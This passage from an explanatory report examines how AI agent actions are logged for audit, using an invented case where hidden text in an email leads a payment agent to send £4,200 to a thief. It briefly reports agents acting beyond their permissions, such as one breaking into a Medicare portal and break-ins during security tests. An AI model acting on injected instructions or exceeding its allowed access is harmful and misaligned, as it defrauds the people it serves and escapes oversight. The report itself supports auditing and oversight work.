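If Dana's firm switched to the latest version on 1 April, a search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would find only the runs after that date. The March payment would be missing from the results even though its trace was intact, and an investigator who didn't know about the switch might conclude that the firm had kept no record of it.

In May 2026, OpenTelemetry's collector gained a component that converts the names used by OpenInference and OpenLLMetry to the standard ones. A firm can use it to get the standard names without changing its instrumentation, but the component can't add information the instrumentation never recorded.

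Using two sources of spans causes the opposite problem. Groves warns that an add-on can duplicate spans a framework already produces. The trace of Dana's run might then contain two `send_payment` spans of £4,200, and the firm could think it had paid the thief twice. If both spans carry the identifier `call_58`, the reader can tell that they describe one call. If either lacks it, the firm may have to check the bank's record to find out how many payments it made.

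Many firms write their own instrumentation, and the quality varies widely. Groves has seen token counts recorded under invented names and messages attached to unrelated spans. He thinks language models can now do much of this work, but warns that they tend to copy the old names because most existing code uses them. He recommends giving the model the current documentation and checking the output with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official list. Weaver can detect a wrong name, but not a correct name attached to the wrong value. Dana's firm could test for both by making a payment to a test account and reading the raw spans.

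Even perfect instrumentation records no prompts, arguments or results until somebody turns on content capture. Support for the separate event that can carry this text varies by programming language, so a firm with tools in two languages might get the text from only one. Turning content capture off again may not remove all the text. Wang describes an option in TrueFoundry's gateway that removes three of the company's own content fields from exported spans, and warns customers to review any other attributes they send. The text of Dana's emails could remain in one of those attributes.

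### Approval, scope, delegation and side effects

A firm could avoid all these problems and still have trouble explaining Dana's payment. TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, reviewed version 1.40 and argued that its authors had a developer in mind, someone looking for bugs. An auditor has different questions, and for four of them the nearest fields fall short:

- Approval: OpenTelemetry has attributes for evaluation results, with sample labels such as "relevant" and "pass". These record how good an answer was. TinyFish found no event for a person's decision and nothing to tie a decision to the action it allowed.
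- Scope: a tool span can give the tool's type, which is `function`, `extension` or `datastore`. The type tells a reader roughly how the tool ran, not what the agent was allowed to do with it. The tools that list Dana's invoices and send her payments could both be functions.
- Delegation: agent IDs and parent identifiers show that the main agent started the sub-agent. They don't show that Dana authorised either of them, and Kovrr adds that a reader can't tell whether an agent used a delegated credential or its own.
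- Side effects: the tool's result is the closest field. For Dana's payment it would hold "accepted", with no attribute for the balance before and after or for the failed recall in May.

Kovrr, which also sells software in this area, thinks such gaps are deliberate. To standardise a verdict such as "complies with policy", OpenTelemetry would have to standardise the policy, and every organisation has its own. That is a good reason to leave out verdicts on whether an action was acceptable, but a weaker one to leave out permission checks, because a log can record the rule and its result whether or not anyone else agrees with the rule.

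A Kubernetes project has proposed fields that do this. (Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines.) Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* sets out what a gateway between agents and tools should record, and adds attributes where it found that OpenTelemetry had none:

- `event.action` is `allow` or `deny`.
- `event.outcome` shows whether the check itself worked. If a check crashed and the gateway let the call through anyway, the entry could read `allow` and `failure`.
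- `security_rule.implicit` marks a decision that came from built-in fallback behaviour and not from a rule somebody wrote.

The third field could distinguish Dana's payment, which went through because no rule applied, from one that had passed a check. The proposal would also send identifiers for the user and the agent with each request, using OpenTelemetry's baggage. Any caller can set baggage values, so the gateway should still rely on a signed token to verify who is making the request.

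One of the proposal's examples shows why the gateway needs its own record. An agent tries to delete a customer's data, and the gateway refuses with an error, but the agent's own span for the same call has the status "OK". Someone who saw only that span could believe the deletion had gone ahead. The example also uses `gen_ai.system`, a name that OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced in version 1.37, although the proposal tells readers to follow those conventions.

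OpenTelemetry lets firms add their own attributes without waiting for a standard. Dana's firm could put the rule and the approval on each payment span tomorrow, but another company's tools wouldn't be able to interpret those fields, which is the problem the shared format was meant to solve.

### Traces for debugging

Shi and DiFranzo found a similar imbalance in published work on agents generally. They reviewed 63 documents, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. One person coded each document for a series of functions, marking a function "clear" if the document gave explicit evidence of it and "partial" if the document mentioned it without enough detail.

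| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits of authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| Checkpoint before the action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces mainly serve debugging. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. They propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and challenge. Dana's payment is well covered for action and trace, at least with content capture on. But there was no checkpoint, only the agent that produced the result checked it, the recall came too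 late, and the supplier had no reference to quote when it complained.

The contrast in the table is probably smaller than it looks. To enter the sample, a document had to describe at least one mechanism between the agent and its actions, which nearly guarantees a high count for tools. The coding rules were also stricter for the later stages. An explicit history of events counted as a trace, but a checkpoint had to come before a consequential action. Including partial cases, traces appear in 60 documents, checkpoints in 46 and ways to challenge an action in 29. The order stays the same, but checkpoints look much less rare. Nobody independently repeated the coding. An automated word search found the same pattern, though its search terms came from the same coding scheme.

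Shi and DiFranzo would derive a separate view for each reader from one record, with the same action identifier on every view. The supplier's view might hold the reference `PAY-3306`, the amount, the account, the firm's claimed authority and the name of somebody who can correct the mistake. They don't recommend recording everything, because a fuller trace can expose workers and customers while the person harmed still can't use it.

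### Other kinds of log

Security teams have their own shared vocabulary, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which AWS, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022. It describes events such as logins and calls to outside services by who acted, on what, and with what result, which is closer to what an auditor would ask. An entry for Dana's payment would put the firm's credential, the payment service and the result in fields that security software can already search. To link the payment to the malicious email, the firm would also have to store the trace identifier in the entry.

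Vendors build their audit logs for administrators who need to know which user accessed which data. Copilot's log includes sensitivity and prompt-injection labels, which a firm using OpenTelemetry would have to add itself. But the vendor chooses the fields and logs only its own products, and customers may not hear about gaps such as the one Pistachio found.

Transcripts from safety tests are at the other extreme. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, saves the messages, tool calls and score of each attempt. Testers can keep the full text because they usually wrote the tasks themselves, so there is no private mailbox like Dana's to protect. Such a transcript would show the hidden line, the summary and the payment in order. It would be less useful for establishing permission, since a test usually has no real user or bank behind it. Transcripts can also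 be a poor guide to effects, because a model may mistake real systems for part of the test, as one did in Anthropic's security tests.

These formats serve different purposes, but they can share records fairly easily. *TRAIL* stored its test runs as OpenTelemetry traces, and a firm could send one payment event to both its security system and its trace store. Dana's firm would benefit more from putting `call_58` and the trace identifier in every copy than from choosing one format, because an investigator could then move from the security team's entry to the email without matching times by hand.

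## How detailed should the record be?

Dana's firm has to decide how much of each run to store and for how long. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts logging methods by what they capture, such as individual calls, messages between agents, context or reasoning. A log could include all of these but only part of each. Chan and colleagues describe a range from high-level summaries, through samples, to a detailed record of everything an agent does. A more detailed log is more useful, but it takes more money and expertise to handle and exposes more private information.

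### The size of a complete log

Storage is the easiest cost to calculate. Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls, each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and the scaffold resends the whole conversation every time. The firm could log the inputs in two ways:

- Store the full input to every call. The first input has 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000. The total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, or about 10 MB at 4 bytes per token.
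- Store only what each call adds. The total is 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 tokens, or about 0.4 MB.

The first log is about 25 times larger, and all the extra text is repetition. Real runs reach similar sizes. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports about 1 million accumulated tokens per issue for coding agents. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent that kept its full context through a chain of 120 dependent steps used 2.37 million input tokens.

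Some popular frameworks save the same text repeatedly. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB file 200 times, about 400 KB of text in total. LangGraph, which saves the whole history at each step, stored 323 MB. The OpenAI Agents SDK appends each message once, and its storage grew no faster than the number of reads. The researchers also wrote a program that stores each block of text once and replaces repeats with references. It made the frameworks' stored data 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and every restored file passed their checks.

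### Rebuilding the full inputs

An investigator who wants to know what the model received at call 37 has to reassemble it from the smaller log. That takes more than the new text:

- The log has to show which items went into each call, and in what order. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the conversation history for all 194 calls they tested, but they took the boundaries between calls from a separate record of the network requests.
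- The system prompt and tool definitions have to be available. Only two of the six frameworks in that test had saved the system prompt with the history. An archive of versions, with a hash for each call, would fill the gap.
- The log has to include changes to earlier items. A scaffold may shorten old tool results partway through a run to save money. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) gives an example in which the text of the second turn shrinks just before the fourth call. A log of additions alone would rebuild the fourth input with the original text, including words the model no longer had.

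The scaffold can also log a hash of each full input it sends. Fifty 64-character hashes take up 3.2 KB, and the investigator would know from a mismatch that a rebuilt input is wrong.

The smaller log is more fragile because losing the entry for call 3 damages the rebuilt input for every later call. Saving a full copy at every tenth call limits the damage and brings the total to 400,000 tokens, or 1.6 MB.

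### What each way of cutting detail loses

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A firm has four main ways to reduce what a log holds or reveals:

| Method | What the firm does | Evidence it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Deletes sensitive values or replaces them with a fixed label | Whether two values match, such as the account paid and the supplier's real one |
| Masking | Keeps part of a value or puts a stand-in in its place | The exact value, which the bank would need to trace the money |
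| Separate storage | Moves the text to a restricted store and leaves a reference | None at first, but all the text if the store deletes it or the reference breaks |
| Sampling | Keeps some runs and drops the rest | Whole runs, including the only one of its kind |

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested redaction on a fault much like Dana's, in which an agent returns the wrong customer's records. They ran three data-processing workflows with invented customers and planted faults, then prepared several versions of each trace. A diagnostic program read each version and proposed a repair, and another program searched it for the identity of the customer in the request.

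| Version of the trace | Wrong-customer faults repaired (of 60) | Runs where the search singled out the customer (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 65 |
| Redaction by pattern, such as anything shaped like an email address | 0 | 225 |
| Removal of named fields, such as the owner's ID | 0 | 221 |
| Comparison facts | 60 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms, consistent within a run | 60 | 0 |

Both kinds of redaction removed the evidence needed for the repair. They also still revealed the customer's identity, because they missed encoded copies of the identifiers in places such as notifications. The unredacted original contained the right customer's details in all 240 runs, but it scored only 65 because it also exposed other customers, so the search often ended in a tie.

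A comparison fact is a statement such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". For Dana's payment, it could be "the account paid is not the supplier's". That reveals the error without showing the account number, but it wouldn't help an investigator find the same account in the email. A consistent pseudonym would, because it would appear in the email, the summary and the payment. The researchers found a similar difference with a second, independently written diagnostic program, which succeeded on all 42 faulty runs with pseudonyms and on 39 with comparison facts.

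The zeros in the table are a best case because the researchers designed the pseudonyms to cover the same forms of identifier the search looked for. Other details can also identify people. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version they read. Removing seven count fields from the version with comparison facts stopped this attack, and the first diagnostic program still repaired every fault. In Dana's trace, the amount and date might be enough for someone who knew the supplier's invoices.

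Some evidence can survive redaction. Nian and colleagues describe signals in agents' output that let an auditor tell which agent wrote each passage after the names are removed. These signals could show that the sub-agent wrote the summary, but not whether the payment broke a rule.

### Guessing a fingerprint

A hash can't be reversed, but anyone who has it can guess the input and check whether the guess produces the same hash. UK mobile numbers start with 07, followed by nine more digits, so there are at most a billion. At 10 million hashes a second, trying them all would take 100 seconds. Trying every eight-digit bank account number would take 10 seconds.

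This also works on longer text if the attacker knows all but a small part of it. For example, if a log stores only a hash of Dana's payment request, someone who knows the format and the amount has to guess only the account number.

Yu and colleagues warn of a related problem in stores that keep each block of text once. Plain hashes let someone test whether a particular short value is in the store, and they reveal when two customers have the same text. The researchers recommend a separate store for each customer, and a salt (random data added before hashing) where a match would itself be sensitive. A salt doesn't help if the attacker gets it along with the hash. A keyed hash is safer if the firm keeps the key away from the log, though anyone with the key can still test guesses.

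### Deleting from a log that resists changes

The level of detail matters more in tamper-evident logs. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that their entries are linked, so deleting one breaks the chain, and that firms keep them for years. Hashing every field would leave policy rules with nothing to match, and encrypted text is still readable to whoever holds the key, who may be the party under audit. The paper therefore proposes deciding field by field how much to disclose.

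*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another approach, encrypting the entries and destroying the keys when the text must be deleted. This makes the text unreadable but keeps the chain intact. Deleting the key for a single entry isn't enough, because the software can recalculate it from a master key that covers a whole period. The firm has to destroy or re-encrypt the master key too. The paper doesn't claim that this satisfies European data protection law.

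Dana's firm could avoid most of the difficulty by putting only a keyed hash of each email in the chain and keeping the text in a separate store, where the firm could delete it normally.

### Matching detail to risk

Chan and colleagues would collect more data from riskier agents, and they suggest that a regulator could require a complete record from an agent in a high-risk setting. Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that can be extended. This resembles Anthropic's practice at the time, which was to keep text for 30 days, or for up to two years if it broke the usage policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that deployers adjust logging to their situation.

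Setting the level of detail by risk is difficult because people often learn which runs were risky only afterwards. Dana's sub-agent could only read emails, so a policy based on risk might have given it the least detailed log in the system. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had been asked to research medical spending, which may also have seemed low-risk.

One solution is for the scaffold to save every run in full for a short time. If the agent then called a tool on the firm's list of consequential actions, the scaffold would keep that run longer, including whatever the agent had read before the call. The firm should write the list itself rather than let a model judge which actions matter, because hidden text could persuade the model that a payment was trivial. The list should also include general-purpose tools such as a shell, whose effects are hard to predict.

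This would preserve the evidence in Dana's case. It would miss harm that involves no obviously consequential call, such as a biased shortlist of job candidates, so the default period still matters. The cases so far suggest that 30 days is too short:

| Case | Time before anyone found the problem |
|---|---|
| Dana's payment (invented) | Six weeks |
| The Medicare portal | Up to eight weeks |
| The earliest break-in during Anthropic's security tests | About three months |

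A firm can decide how long to keep logs based on how long its problems take to surface. If suppliers nearly always report a missing payment within 60 days, keeping logs for 90 days leaves a margin. With 30 runs a day at 0.4 MB each, 90 days of logs would take up only about 1.1 GB. The main drawback is that the firm would be holding other people's emails for that long.

### Customers who contract for no stored data

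A zero-retention agreement, such as the one in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, restricts only the model provider. Dana's firm could still keep its own log, and it would need to because the provider would have no records to help explain the payment.

Agents often use features that fall outside these arrangements because the features need storage:

- Anthropic may keep data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days.
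- Agent sessions that Anthropic hosts remain until the customer deletes them.
- Calls through Anthropic's own MCP connector follow its standard retention policy.
- If automated safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years.

Dana's scaffold connects directly to the firm's payment tool, so the zero-retention promise would cover the payment call unless the safety systems flagged it. If the firm switched to Anthropic's MCP connector, the promise would no longer cover the call. OpenAI also warns that some of its features may store data even with zero retention switched on.

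According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day retention introduced with Fable 5 now applies to six models. Customers can accept it in one workspace and keep zero retention in others. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic predicted that the policy "will be unpopular" and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic has since offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models for internal applications while it introduces a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. OpenAI also requires customers to set up storage they control if they combine zero retention with its Private Safety Processing.

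Customers may avoid having the provider store their data but still have to store some of it themselves. This helps investigations if the customer can use the data for its own purposes, though the customer might then hold the only copy.

### The whole record

The document below combines the records of Dana's payment, with a comment after each field showing how long to keep it. (Standard JSON doesn't allow comments, so a real log would leave them out.)

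- **Always**: keep for every tool call, for as long as the log exists.
- **Consequential**: keep for just as long, but only for actions that are hard to undo.
- **Brief**: keep for every run, then delete after 90 days unless someone extends the period.

This grading combines the proposals, and nobody has tested it. The first group draws mainly on Surapani and colleagues, who want authority and outcomes logged for each call. The second follows the argument for matching detail to risk, and the third follows Ezell and colleagues' default period. Names that start with `gen_ai` are OpenTelemetry's, and the others are invented.

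```
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e...a904",               // always
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "conv_8812",   // always

  "who": {
    "user": "dana",                        // always
    "owner": "head of payment systems",    // always
    "gen_ai.agent.id": "agent_payments",   // always
    "agent_copy": "copy_07"                // always
  },

  "versions": {
    "gen_ai.agent.version": "3.2.0",       // always
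    "gen_ai.request.model":
      "example-model",                     // always
    "gen_ai.response.model":
      "example-model-0115",                // always
    "settings": "temperature 0.2,
      medium reasoning effort",            // always
    "system_prompt_hash": "4be1...09d7",   // always
    "tool_definitions_hash":
      "a2f0...7c3e"                        // always
  },

  "call": {
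    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_58",      // always
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "send_payment",    // always
    "tool_version": "2.1",                 // always
    "requested_by": "resp_204",            // always
    "started": "2026-03-16T09:14:07.220Z", // always
    "ended": "2026-03-16T09:14:08.945Z",   // always
    "outcome": "completed",                // always
    "proposed": {"amount": 4200,
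      "account": "7731"},                  // consequential
    "executed": {"amount": 4200,
      "account": "7731",
      "currency": "GBP"},                  // consequential
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result":
      {"status": "accepted"}               // consequential
  },

  "permission": {
    "scope": "payments:send",              // always
    "policy_version": 14,                  // always
    "rule": "none applied",                // always
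    "approval": "not asked"                // always
  },

  "effect": {
    "our_ref": "PAY-3306",                 // always
    "bank_ref": "TX-90417",                // always
    "balance_before": 61300,               // consequential
    "balance_after": 57100,                // consequential
    "payee_saved": "7731",                 // consequential
    "later": "settled 16 March,
      recall refused 1 May"                // consequential
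  },

  "inputs": {
    "full_input_hash": "e55d...20b8",      // always
    "account_came_from":
      ["mail-search summary", "msg_512"],  // always
    "outside_emails": "in_0877",           // consequential
    "mail_search_summary": "in_0879",      // consequential
    "colleagues_emails": "in_0880",        // brief
    "rest_of_transcript": "in_0881"        // brief
  },

  "reasoning": {
    "gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens":
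      1240,                                // always
    "stated_reason": "Invoice approved.
      Account from mail-search summary.",  // consequential
    "encrypted_copy": "in_0878",           // consequential
    "provider_summary": "Paying the
      approved invoices with the latest
      supplier details"                    // brief
  }
}
```

Values such as `in_0877` are references to the restricted store, so most of the text stays out of the main log. (A few long values run over two lines to fit.)

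If the supplier had complained after five months, the firm would have lost the fields marked "brief" but could still trace account 7731 to the outside email. A thief who had broken into a colleague's mailbox and sent the false bank details from there would be harder to catch, because the firm would have deleted its copy of that internal email after 90 days. The record would still include the email's identifier, so an investigator could find the original in Dana's mailbox if she hadn't deleted it.
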